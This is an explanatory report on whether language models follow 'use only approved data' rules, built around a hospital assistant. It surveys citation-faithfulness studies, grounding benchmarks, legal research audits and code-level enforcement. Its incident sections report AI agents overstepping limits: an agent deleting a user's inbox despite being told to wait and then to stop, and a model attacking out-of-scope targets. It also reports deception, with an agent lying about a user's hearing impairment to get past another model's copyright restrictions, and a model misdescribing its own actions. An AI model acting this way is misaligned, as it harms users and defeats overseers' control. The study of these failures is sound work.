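| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 66 of 70 |

The models took most claims from the passages. Larger Qwen models used memory more, perhaps because they had memorized more of the facts, although the intervals for the middle sizes overlap. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B used memory at nearly twice the rate of the similarly sized Qwen model.

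The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters gave citations for between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, close to the 93% to 98% for claims from the passages. The two smallest models often left out citations for both kinds of claims.

### What the rates depend on

The rates depend heavily on how far the program moved the date. The table above covers changes of 18 to 40 years, but Abbas and colleagues also tested smaller and larger changes on two of the models.

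| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may be right to reject an absurd date, so the smallest change to a record gives the best estimate of how often the model ignores a plausible one. Even then, the test only measures whether the answer follows the record or the training text when they differ. When both give 40 mg, both raise the logit for "40", and there may be no single source to identify.

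In 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, Qwen2.5-14B produced a third kind of reply, which included both the false value and the one from its training, with a warning that the source looked wrong. The researchers counted these claims as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. On the ward, such a reply could be the most useful kind, because it gives the nurse the record's dose and a reason to check it. But "use only approved data", taken literally, rules out the warning, because the warning relies on the model's training. A hospital that wants such warnings has to ask for them in the system prompt.

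An early version of the experiment changed the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then have 2029 in its text, and a model that took "2016" from the title would seem to have used its memory. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Other studies that edit documents in this way could have the same problem.

Three people also judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority verdict matched the labels for 83% of the answers. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the people attributed the claim to memory when the label attributed it to the passages, often because the answer repeated the false value while disputing it. If the people were right, the automatic labels underestimate the use of memory.

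The experiment covers small open models and mostly claims containing a date or other number that the program could replace. On two other question sets, far fewer answers contained such a value. The rates for Qwen2.5-7B were 4.5% and 2.4%, based on only four and three claims from memory.

The study also doesn't directly test the hospital's instruction. It used the default prompts from ALCE, a widely used benchmark for answers with citations, but the paper doesn't print their wording or compare prompts with and without a "use only" rule. The researchers left out the chat template because the models largely ignored the citation format with one. The rates therefore show how often these models relied on memory when they had passages, but not how much a system prompt could reduce this. The prompt does make some difference, since the rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5.4% with no worked examples to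 12.6% with four. Supplying ten passages instead of one made no clear difference.

### Why checking the citation is not enough

The usual automatic check on a citation is an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. Abbas and colleagues measured how often the check rated a random claim from memory as less supported than a random claim from the passages. A perfect check would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The check scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and three other entailment models were not useful either.

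Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so a check for agreement detects no problem. This explains ordinary use well. If the record and the training text both contain the figure 40 mg, the record supports the reply, and even a perfect check for agreement should pass the citation.

But agreement doesn't explain the result in this experiment, because the program had removed the original value from the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained the claimed value. The check still gave those claims higher support scores on average than the claims from the passages (0.329 against 0.214). It seems to have missed the changed dates, perhaps because the passages were otherwise about the right subject. A program that looked for the claimed value in the cited passage would have flagged all 35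 claims, along with 3.5% of the cited claims from the passages.

Better software can therefore catch the missed contradictions. But when the model's memory and the record agree, as they usually do for approved facts, a match between the answer and the record can't show which of them the answer came from.

Removing a passage and checking whether the model still favours the same answer doesn't solve this either. The answer's probability can stay high even if the removed passage was the source, because the model may find the value in another passage or already have it in memory. On the same scale from a coin toss to a perfect check, this method scored only 0.54 to 0.67.

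The most useful signals, which scored about 0.79 on average, compared the model's next-token distribution at the disputed value with and without the passages. If the model already gives "1037" a high probability without the passages, memory is a more likely source. But a model that can produce a value from memory may still have taken it from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without the passages for 220 of the claims, and in 191 of those it still followed the altered passages.

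A simple calculation shows whether such a signal is worth acting on. Suppose that missing a claim from memory costs $c$ times as much as checking a sound claim unnecessarily, and that a share $P$ of the flagged claims really came from memory. The average gain from each flag is

$$cP - (1-P) = (1+c)P - 1$$

which is positive only if $P$ is greater than $1/(1+c)$. With equal costs, more than half the flags have to be right. The best result was 45%. A hospital that considered a missed claim five times as costly would need only about 17%. At that ratio, flagging reduced the total cost by up to 46% for Qwen2.5-14B, but staff would have had to check 35% of the claims.

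### Benchmarks that tell a model to use only a document

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests an instruction very similar to the hospital's. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 examples, each with a document, a request and a system instruction to rely only on the document. One of these instructions ends "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources." The documents cover fields such as medicine, law and finance, and are up to 32,000 tokens long. The requests ask for long answers, such as summaries, but don't require expert knowledge or complex reasoning.

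Three language models judge each answer in two stages. They first decide whether it properly addresses the request, because a vague answer could otherwise score well by saying almost nothing. They then decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer.

The original judges were unreliable on individual answers. Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 402 answers. Even with the best prompt for each judge, GPT-4o passed 32% of the answers that people marked as ungrounded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56%. The judges also rejected 5% to 17% of the grounded answers.

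These errors can cancel out in an average. If 80% of a model's answers were grounded, a judge with Claude's error rates would pass about 80% of all the answers but misjudge about 18% of them. Its overall score may be roughly right, but the hospital couldn't trust it to approve a single reply about a patient.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led the early results with 83.6%. The benchmark's second version kept the same examples but used new judges, so its scores are not comparable with the early ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best model in its December 2025 results, with 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. In March 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko ranked GPT-5.2 first with 76.17%. Developers have released stronger models since.

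Newer models did not always score higher on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored about five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered more factual questions from memory (76.4% against 63.2%).

A score of 76% means that 24% of answers failed, not that 24% of the model's claims were unsupported. If each answer contained 20 claims, and each claim had an independent 1.4% chance of error, about 24% of answers would fail. Some answers also fail because they don't address the request properly. A reply containing only a dose would probably do much better than these long answers, but a discharge summary would be closer to the benchmark.

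The benchmark measures whether the document supports the answer, not whether the answer came from it. Jacovi and colleagues say that a model should also avoid using its training to fulfil the request, but a judge sees only the text and can't check this. They took the documents from the internet and acknowledge that some may have been in the models' training data, so a model could answer entirely from memory and still get full marks.

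### Errors in copying and summarising records

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) evaluates a prototype assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, which runs on an Android device and retrieves passages from 87 clinical guideline documents. A planned field study did not go ahead, so the results come from benchmark questions and AI judges, and no nurses or patients took part.

Ren gave three models the same highly relevant passages for 2,989 questions to separate the models' errors from search errors. He counted an answer as unfaithful if it contradicted the passages or added a clinical claim they didn't support. One model flagged possible errors, and GPT-5 sorted them by type. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful answers under three system prompts.

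| Model | Basic prompt | Prompt asking for concrete guidance | Same prompt with a consultation structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 6.26 | 6.46 | 6.72 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.64 | 3.31 | 3.55 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.51 | 3.71 | 0.97 |

Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 are both small enough to run on the device, but Gemma 3n contradicted the passages about twice as often as Gemma 4 under every prompt. With the basic prompt, Gemma 3n did so in 91 answers and Gemma 4 in 51. Changing the prompt moved either model's rate by less than one percentage point, so choosing Gemma 4 over Gemma 3n helped much more. The prompt mattered more for Qwen, a far larger model, whose best and worst rates differed by nearly three percentage points.

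The middle prompt, which Ren chose for the prototype, addressed a problem found on a separate set of clinical cases, where Gemma 4 had often told nurses to see a doctor instead of giving any first steps. The prompt reduced such replies from 32.7% to 3.2%. In the test with supplied passages, however, the number of answers with unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. The instruction to be more helpful had conflicted with staying within the passages, and "always answer" might do the same on the ward.

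The prototype's prompt tells the model to use the passages if they're relevant and otherwise to answer from established medical knowledge, so none of this shows that a strict "use only" rule would fail.

The rates in the table are also probably too low for a hospital that wants nothing beyond its records. The first judge missed some errors, so GPT-5 rechecked 50 answers that judge had passed for each combination of model and prompt. Extrapolating from these samples gave much higher rates, from 19.1% for Gemma 4 with the basic prompt to 96.0% for Qwen with the longest prompt. Ren rejects these estimates because they penalise long answers that add sound medical advice missing from the three supplied passages. That is reasonable if the aim is to find medical errors, but such advice still violates "use only approved data". The samples are too small to give a precise rate for these additions,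 but they suggest that the additions are much more common than the table implies.

Omissions don't count in these rates either, although a missing line about kidney disease could harm a patient. The search can cause an omission, as it did when two questions described the same pregnant patient in different words. One question used "severe nausea", and the search found a passage that named suitable drugs, which the reply listed. The other used "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy. The search then found less useful passages, and the reply said only that "an antiemetic will be given".

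The second reply also contained an incorrect citation. It mentioned the drug prednisolone and cited the second passage, a student exercise with no treatment information. A nurse who followed the citation would not find the supporting statement, which was in the first passage.

Ren found 16 questions for which the model received conflicting passages from the guidelines. One World Health Organization document puts the start of active labour at a cervical dilatation of 4 cm, and another at 5 cm. A model can copy either figure accurately and still contradict an approved record. The instruction "use only approved data" doesn't specify which figure to use, so the hospital has to resolve such conflicts in the records or tell the model which document takes priority.

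### Why a model cannot certify its own sources

The hospital might ask the assistant to end every reply with "I used only approved data". The assistant would generate that sentence just as it generates a line naming the record as the source, and the instruction makes the sentence likely to appear whether the dose is right or wrong.

The weights also contain no usable label showing where a fact came from. Research reviewed in *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) indicates that a fact is spread across many of a model's neurons, the small computing units within its layers. Different methods of locating the fact, and different questions about it, can pick out very different neurons. Even if engineers could find where a model stores "40 mg", they would still need to know which document it came from.

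*SPARK* presents a method meant to control the influence of the model's memory without locating individual facts. The method adds a small trained component that strengthens or weakens the output of certain layers at each token, and training rewards answers faithful to the supplied text. It improved on competing methods by up to 3.49% on standard tests. Such training can make a model rely more on the record, but it doesn't show which source the model used for a particular answer.

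Wallat and colleagues treat a citation written along with an answer as a kind of self-explanation, since it is the model's own account of where a claim came from. In *Cited but Unused*, 8.2% of all claims by Qwen2.5-7B came from memory, compared with 35 of the 408 claims that carried a citation (8.6%). A citation was therefore no evidence that the model had used the passages.

Likewise, a model's written assurance that it used the record is evidence of the answer's source only if the model is more likely to give it when it used the record than when it didn't. Neither study asked models to state that they had used only approved data, so the citation results are indirect evidence about such assurances. The hospital could test them by altering records and checking whether the model omits the assurance when its answer lacks the altered value.

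### When a correct answer is enough

A nurse who needs the Velmarin dose may not care where the model got it. If the reply gives 40 mg and the current record lists the same dose, the patient gets the right treatment. A nurse who opens the record and finds 40 mg has a good reason to give that dose, however the model arrived at it. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce, which seems too strong in this case.

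Requiring a model to use the supplied text can also make its answers less complete. In one of Ren's comparisons, Gemma 4 conveyed about 33% of the key facts in expert answers without retrieved passages and 28% with them. Ren still kept the search, partly because citations let a clinician check the advice. If someone reliably checks every dose against the current record, a correct answer with a correct citation is enough for most purposes.

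An unfaithful citation is less satisfactory when nobody opens the record, because readers then treat it as a reason to trust the model's process, and it gives a false picture of that process. Wallat and colleagues make a similar point about law and medicine, where documents can be complex and answers can be hard to check against them. A nurse can compare two numbers in seconds, but checking that a two-page summary has left out nothing important may take longer than reading the original.

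A correct citation is enough if an audit rule requires only a current record that supports each dose. But the rule may also require the hospital to show that the assistant derived each dose from that record, which a matching figure and a citation don't prove. The hospital would need evidence of how the system produced the answer, and the model's own statement can't provide it.

The source of an answer also matters when a record changes. Suppose the record and the training text both list the dose as 40 mg, and the assistant passes every test by answering from memory. If the hospital then lowers the approved dose to 30 mg and updates the record, the assistant may still answer 40 mg and cite the new record, because its weights haven't changed. The earlier tests couldn't reveal this problem because both sources gave the same dose.

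Changing a value in the passages is much like revising a record. With the smallest changes to dates, Qwen2.5-7B kept the old value in 4.6% of cases and Qwen2.5-14B in 8.5%. These figures don't predict how often a different model would fail with drug doses, but the hospital can measure that for its own model. Before it issues a new edition, it can make plausible changes to a test copy of the records, ask the model about the changed entries and count how often it answers with the old doses.

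## Failures and audits in deployed systems

The hospital can alter a test copy of its records because it runs the assistant. Researchers who study someone else's product usually can't do that or read its system prompt. They can query the product or collect reports from its users. This evidence comes from real use with real stakes, so it can reveal failures that no experimenter thought to test. But it rarely includes a count of the times the system worked, the full text the model received, or independent confirmation of the failure.

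The missing text matters because a broken rule can have several causes. Suppose a newspaper reports that the assistant told a nurse to give 80 mg of Velmarin, despite the line "use only approved data". There are at least four possible explanations:

- The rule was absent, because software had cut or summarised the text that contained it.
- The model misread the rule, for example by treating a withdrawn entry as approved.
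- The rule was there, but something else outweighed it, such as the dose in the training text.
- The rule was impossible to follow, because the search found nothing and the prompt demanded a dose.

The nurse would see the same reply in all four cases, but each would need a different fix.

### Legal research tools

Some vendors sell legal research assistants that answer from a trusted collection, which is roughly what the hospital wants. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext said its controls limited its assistant to reliable sources "or not to answer at all". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims on one LexisNexis product and two from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw.

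The researchers registered 202 legal questions in advance so that they couldn't later favour the ones the tools got wrong. The questions included bar exam problems, disagreements between courts, simple facts and false premises. They pasted the questions into the tools' chat windows between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. An additional grader, working only from the written criteria, gave the same verdict on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

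An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last three columns of the table show how often each cause contributed to a tool's hallucinated answers, and one answer could have several causes.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor search results | Source that didn't apply | Reasoning error |
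|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 23% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 34% | 34% | 49% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without documents. But the two Thomson Reuters tools also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy. Ask Practical Law AI kept its hallucination rate down largely by giving incomplete answers. Excluding those, close to half of its answers were hallucinated.

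These rates show that the advertising overstated what the products could do, but they don't measure how often a model disobeyed an instruction. Nobody outside the companies knows what the system prompts contained. If the search returned the wrong documents, the model may have had no way to answer correctly from the trusted database. If the model relied on a court decision that a higher court had since overturned, it may still have followed "use only approved data", since the decision was in the database.

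In one answer, the model looks more like it relied on its training over the retrieved documents. Asked when the "undue burden" standard applies to abortion laws, Ask Practical Law AI described it as current law, although the Supreme Court had discarded it in 2022. All three articles the answer cited discuss the reversal. The older rule is probably far more common in training text, but the model could also have received extracts that left out the reversal. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had retrieved, but not which passages reached the model, and they could not trace each error to a single cause.

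The test questions were deliberately difficult, and the resulting figures are not meant as an estimate of errors in everyday legal work. The products tested are also more than two years old, and LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests.

### Later legal audits

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports more favourable results from a July 2025 test. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Three legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, and so did ChatGPT. A group of lawyers working without generative AI scored lower than every product on all three measures. Magesh and colleagues had no such comparison, which is useful because the alternative to an imperfect tool is often a person who also makes mistakes.

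However, the results may make the industry's products look better than they are, because vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took the test but kept its results private. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. The study therefore can't show whether the LexisNexis and Westlaw products have improved.

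Its graders could also give partial credit when ChatGPT reported that it couldn't find a particular law or judgment and then answered from its own knowledge, as it sometimes did. A lawyer might find that helpful, but the hospital wants to forbid the equivalent on the ward, such as "I can't find the record, but the usual dose is 80 mg".

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed eight systems that the researchers had built and could inspect, using 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support. With GPT-5 as the model, the range was 8% to 36%, depending on the search method and the body of law. In GPT-5's best configuration for data protection law, only 1.5% of claims were faulty on average, but each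 answer contained about 18 claims, so 20% of answers had at least one fault.

The study's stricter count is less reliable. It covers only contradicted claims, so it should never exceed the broader count, but for several systems it does.

When nobody catches such errors, they can end up in court filings. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026 alone. In 933 of these matters, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. Filings before a federal court in October 2026 contained propositions from a Westlaw AI tool, and the filings' author admitted not checking those propositions. The tracker can't provide an error rate because it doesn't count correct citations. Its total also doesn't show how many errors came from tools that were supposed to use only trusted sources.

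Demir also tested what models do when the correct answer is missing. In 1,670 multiple-choice questions about what a court had decided, he replaced the correct option with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six general-purpose models still chose a wrong decision in 38% to 86% of the questions. This was an experiment, not a study of deployed systems, but it suggests how a model could give a confident citation after a failed search, even when it is allowed to decline.

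### The deleted inbox

The best-known report of an agent breaking a plain instruction comes from Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026, she wrote on X about OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's computer and accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that she had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her real one. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on. She called the episode a "rookie mistake".

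Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary lost her instruction. If so, the agent no longer had the instruction when it started deleting emails. This is plausible, since the laboratory test modelled on a case like hers produced the same failure. But in a few sessions of that test, the agent deleted emails even though the summary had kept the instruction. Only the summary from Yue's own session could show whether her instruction was lost.

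Her stop messages need a separate explanation because she sent them after the deletions had begun. Simon Willison, a programmer, reproduced her post on his blog and described her screenshots, which show "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that, while the agent kept running commands. The screenshots don't show whether the software held her messages back until the model had finished its current series of actions, or the model received them and carried on.

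*Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the agent later apologised for violating the director's instruction. The apology doesn't prove that the agent still had the instruction when it deleted the emails, because a model can apologise after a user complains whether or not it had the rule earlier.

Nearly everything known about the case comes from Yue, including the screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page attributes the compaction explanation to her and says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Fortune reports that she lost her entire inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) says she lost about 200 emails. She had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing story, and the screenshots support the main events, but the screenshots can't confirm that compaction was the cause.

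The case also does not directly test a system prompt. VelvetShark, a guide to OpenClaw's memory, explains that Yue gave the instruction in the chat and never saved it to a file. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, weeks of good behaviour there gave no evidence about what would happen after compaction.

### Counting reports from users

Collecting many reports reduces reliance on any one person's account. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, gathered 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They first read posts by hand to list the ways agents failed the people who gave them work. GPT-5.1 helped them find missing categories, bringing the list to 23. It then sorted the whole collection, finding 4,367 posts that described a failure and extracting 6,623 separate instances.

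The agent acted outside the scope of its task in 498 instances (7.5%), which the study calls unsanctioned scope expansion. It violated an explicit instruction in another 863 (13.0%), the category closest to breaking "use only approved data". In 276 (4.2%), it took a consequential step without asking, much as Yue's agent did.

The 7.5% is a share of complaints, so it depends on what else people complained about. If nobody had reported the 1,620 instances of agents running on without progress or using too many resources, the share would have been about 10%, even with agents overstepping just as often. Neither this figure nor the other percentages are failure rates, which would require the number of tasks people gave their agents, including the uneventful ones that nobody posts about. Mittal and colleagues excluded success stories and explain that they used Reddit to find kinds of failure, not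 to measure how common each kind is.

The Reddit counts were also checked against a survey of 73 experienced users, who reported which failures they had encountered. The two rankings of failures had almost no correlation (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the survey's ranking is rough, but the result gives no support for using Reddit counts as a measure of how common each failure is.

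Automatic sorting by GPT-5.1 adds some uncertainty. In a comparison with human labels on 95 posts, 95% of the failures it reported were real, and it found 66% of the failures that people identified. GPT-5.1 had already flagged most of these posts, so the comparison provides little evidence about failures in posts it did not flag.

Violations of instructions and agreed plans, together with two smaller categories, fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures over the 18 months. Better models may be part of the reason for the drop, but complaints about wasted time and money also grew, which would lower the share of everything else.

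It is also seldom clear from a post why an agent broke a rule. The user may remember the instruction as clearer than it was, or may not know that the software had shortened the conversation history. Even so, people in the survey most often said they had changed the instructions after a failure (36% of longer-term fixes). This would help if the model had misread the rule, but probably not if the rule was no longer in the text the model received.

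A separate count of nearly 700 cases received more press attention. It comes from *Scheming in the Wild*, a report by the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers searched conversations with AI systems that users had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) summarizes the cases as systems ignoring instructions, evading safeguards and deceiving people.

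The definition of an incident covered more than disobedience. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*, an incident counted if a system acted against its user's intentions or took covert or deceptive action. Common Dreams describes one in which an agent was deceptive while trying to do what its user had asked. Claude Code, a programming agent, was helping a user transcribe a YouTube video, and it got past another model's copyright restrictions by claiming that the user had a hearing impairment.

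Even the number of conversations searched is unclear. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives over 18,000, while OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, a weaker source, gives more than 180,000. The incidents make up about 4% of the first total or 0.4% of the second, but neither percentage is a failure rate, because people choose which conversations to share. The reported 4.9-fold rise over the six months also depends on what people shared. Agents may have misbehaved more often, but more people may also have been using them or posting about them.

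### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Unlike these outside studies, a developer testing its own model has the full prompt, a record of every action and a count of successes. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra based on such tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also described its actions less accurately than its predecessor did. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued without asking permission or used external tools when this was unsafe.

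The press accounts, which draw on a report in the Wall Street Journal, give no failure rates and don't describe the tests. It is unclear whether the prompts stated the limits explicitly or left the model to infer them, so the cause of the failures remains unknown outside OpenAI. The decision to cancel the release is still good evidence that the problem persists in the newest models, since cancelling is expensive and OpenAI had good reason to want the tests to go well.

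One possible reason, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, is that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain described a difficult balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within permitted limits. For an agent looking for a Velmarin dose, an empty search result and the rule against looking elsewhere are both obstacles.

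More is public about the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the AI Security Institute tested in simulated cyberattacks with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes attacked targets even though the prompt prohibited anything not listed as in scope. In some runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The rule was in the prompt and the model had interpreted it correctly at least once, so "outweighed" is the best description. The model may also have behaved differently because it detected the simulation.

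OpenAI plans to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor. Until developers can predict such setbacks, the hospital can't assume that a newer model will follow its system prompt as well as the old one, so it should repeat its tests before every upgrade.

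## What code outside the model can enforce and verify

The hospital can measure how often the assistant breaks a rule by repeating its tests before an upgrade, but the tests don't prevent violations. Ordinary software around the model can prevent violations of some rules. A program can control which documents enter the prompt, which tokens decoding may pick, what appears on the nurse's screen and which actions take effect. Each of these programs enforces a precisely written rule that covers only part of "use only approved data", so the hospital needs to know what that rule leaves out.

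### Constraining the form of the answer

Suppose the hospital's other software has to read the assistant's replies, so each reply must be in JSON, a text format that gives every value a labelled field. The fields here are the drug's name and its daily dose in milligrams. Constrained decoding enforces the format in four steps:

1. A developer writes a grammar or schema, a formal description of every permitted output.
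2. Before each new token, a parser works out which tokens could continue the text towards a permitted output.
3. The software sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, so their probability is exactly zero.
4. Decoding picks one of the remaining tokens, and the cycle repeats.

*Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of a simple JSON object, where the only valid tokens after the opening brace are a quotation mark, which begins a field name, and a closing brace, which leaves the object empty.

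If the mask is exact, every finished output has the right form, but *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that this doesn't guarantee that the model finishes or that the content is correct. For example, a JSON reply that reaches its length limit halfway through a field is invalid. Speed is becoming less of a drawback. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) present a method that computes masks up to 700 times faster than competing methods for complex programming languages and brings overall speed close to unconstrained decoding.

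The grammar accepts a dose of 80 as readily as a dose of 40, because both are whole numbers. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of result "wrong answer, valid schema". Masking can even make the wrong dose more likely. If $a(v)$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the masked probability of token $v$ is

$$p_{\text{mask}}(v) = \frac{p(v)\,a(v)}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_w p(w)\,a(w)$$

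where $Z_t$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$. Suppose the model gives "40" a probability of 60%, "80" 20%, and words such as "forty" the other 20%. The mask removes the words, so "40" rises to 75% and "80" to 25%.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to prove that masking cannot make the right answer less likely if the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same and the grammar permits that answer. This is because each step divides the answer's probability by $Z_t$, which is never greater than one.

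The proof no longer applies if the grammar excludes the right answer. Suppose the search finds no Velmarin entry, and the model gives "no record found" a 95% probability and "80" a 5% probability. A grammar that requires a number rules out "no record found" and leaves "80" as almost the only choice. The hospital therefore has to include "not found" among the permitted values.

Even then, masking can change the balance between permitted answers, because it works one token at a time. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, describe the standard method as myopic. Suppose the grammar permits only "40 mg" and "Not found", and the unconstrained model would write:

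- "40 mg" 30% of the time
- "Not found" 10% of the time
- "Not sure, but probably 80 mg" 60% of the time

A filter that rejects whole answers would leave "40 mg" at 75% and "Not found" at 25%. A token mask allows every reply that begins with "Not" and forces it to continue with "found", which raises "Not found" to 70%. Here the shift only makes the assistant less helpful, but a different grammar could make a wrong dose more likely.

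In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often models' output fits a schema and how often its values are correct. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema in the prompt. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, produced output that fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right, and 46.9% of its replies were right in every field. The strict scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American", so some of these errors would do no harm, but a wrong dose in the right field would.

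*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that field names also influence the answer, because the model generates each name before its value. Renaming "dose" to "approved_dose" might help the hospital, but the new name would be another soft constraint.

### Keeping unapproved documents out of the prompt

A program can look up whether an entry's approval has lapsed, which the model can't determine. Suppose the hospital keeps a register that records each entry's status, its edition and the staff groups allowed to read it. When the nurse asks about Velmarin, the software confirms her identity, searches only the current entries open to her, and checks the register again just before adding the results to the prompt. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes such repeated checks as an advance on systems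 that verify a user only before the search. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers a method that repeats the check at every link when a search follows links between records.

If the register is correct and every route into the prompt passes through the filter, no text from a withdrawn entry can reach the model. The conversation history has to be filtered too, because it might still contain an entry that the hospital withdrew an hour ago.

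The filter can't stop the model from answering "80 mg" from its training data, and it doesn't check what the approved documents contain. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* warns that someone can plant malicious instructions in a document that every user is allowed to read.

Leaving access decisions to a model is less reliable than enforcing them in code. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that write database queries for users with different permissions, and compared prompting, a separate verification step and fine-tuning. Verification made refusals more precise, but models that leaked less tended to refuse too much, and those that answered more freely risked exceeding a user's permissions. A filter in code avoids this trade-off when the register records the permission exactly. It also has drawbacks, because access and privacy controls commonly reduce usefulness,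 speed or search quality, according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

### Letting code copy the value

Models can usually copy one number correctly, but long lists are harder. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), some models reliably copied 100 high-precision numbers into a program, but none copied 300 or 500 without an error. Code can copy a list of any length exactly, so one solution is to have the model identify the values and let code copy them.

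*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of this kind called SymGen. The software gives the model a record divided into named fields. The model writes ordinary text but puts a field's name where the value should go, as in "The approved daily dose of Velmarin is [dose]." A parser then replaces the field name with the stored value.

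The inserted number always matches the chosen field and can be shown to have come from the record. If the hospital lowers the approved dose to 30 mg, the next reply will show 30 mg, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

The model can still choose the wrong field. For a patient with kidney disease whose record specifies half the standard dose, a reference to the standard dose gives 40 mg instead of 20 mg. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games and found that 99.77% were correct for GPT-3.5 and 99.52% for GPT-4. These rates are high for 2023 models working from long tables of statistics. But if each reference had an independent 0.48% chance of error, a discharge summary with ten references would have about a 4.7% chance of at least one error.

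Some references also pointed to fields that didn't exist, and the software printed "undefined" instead. This happened at least once in 4% of the game summaries in GPT-3.5's worst setting. This failure is fairly safe, because a nurse who sees "undefined" can tell that the dose is missing.

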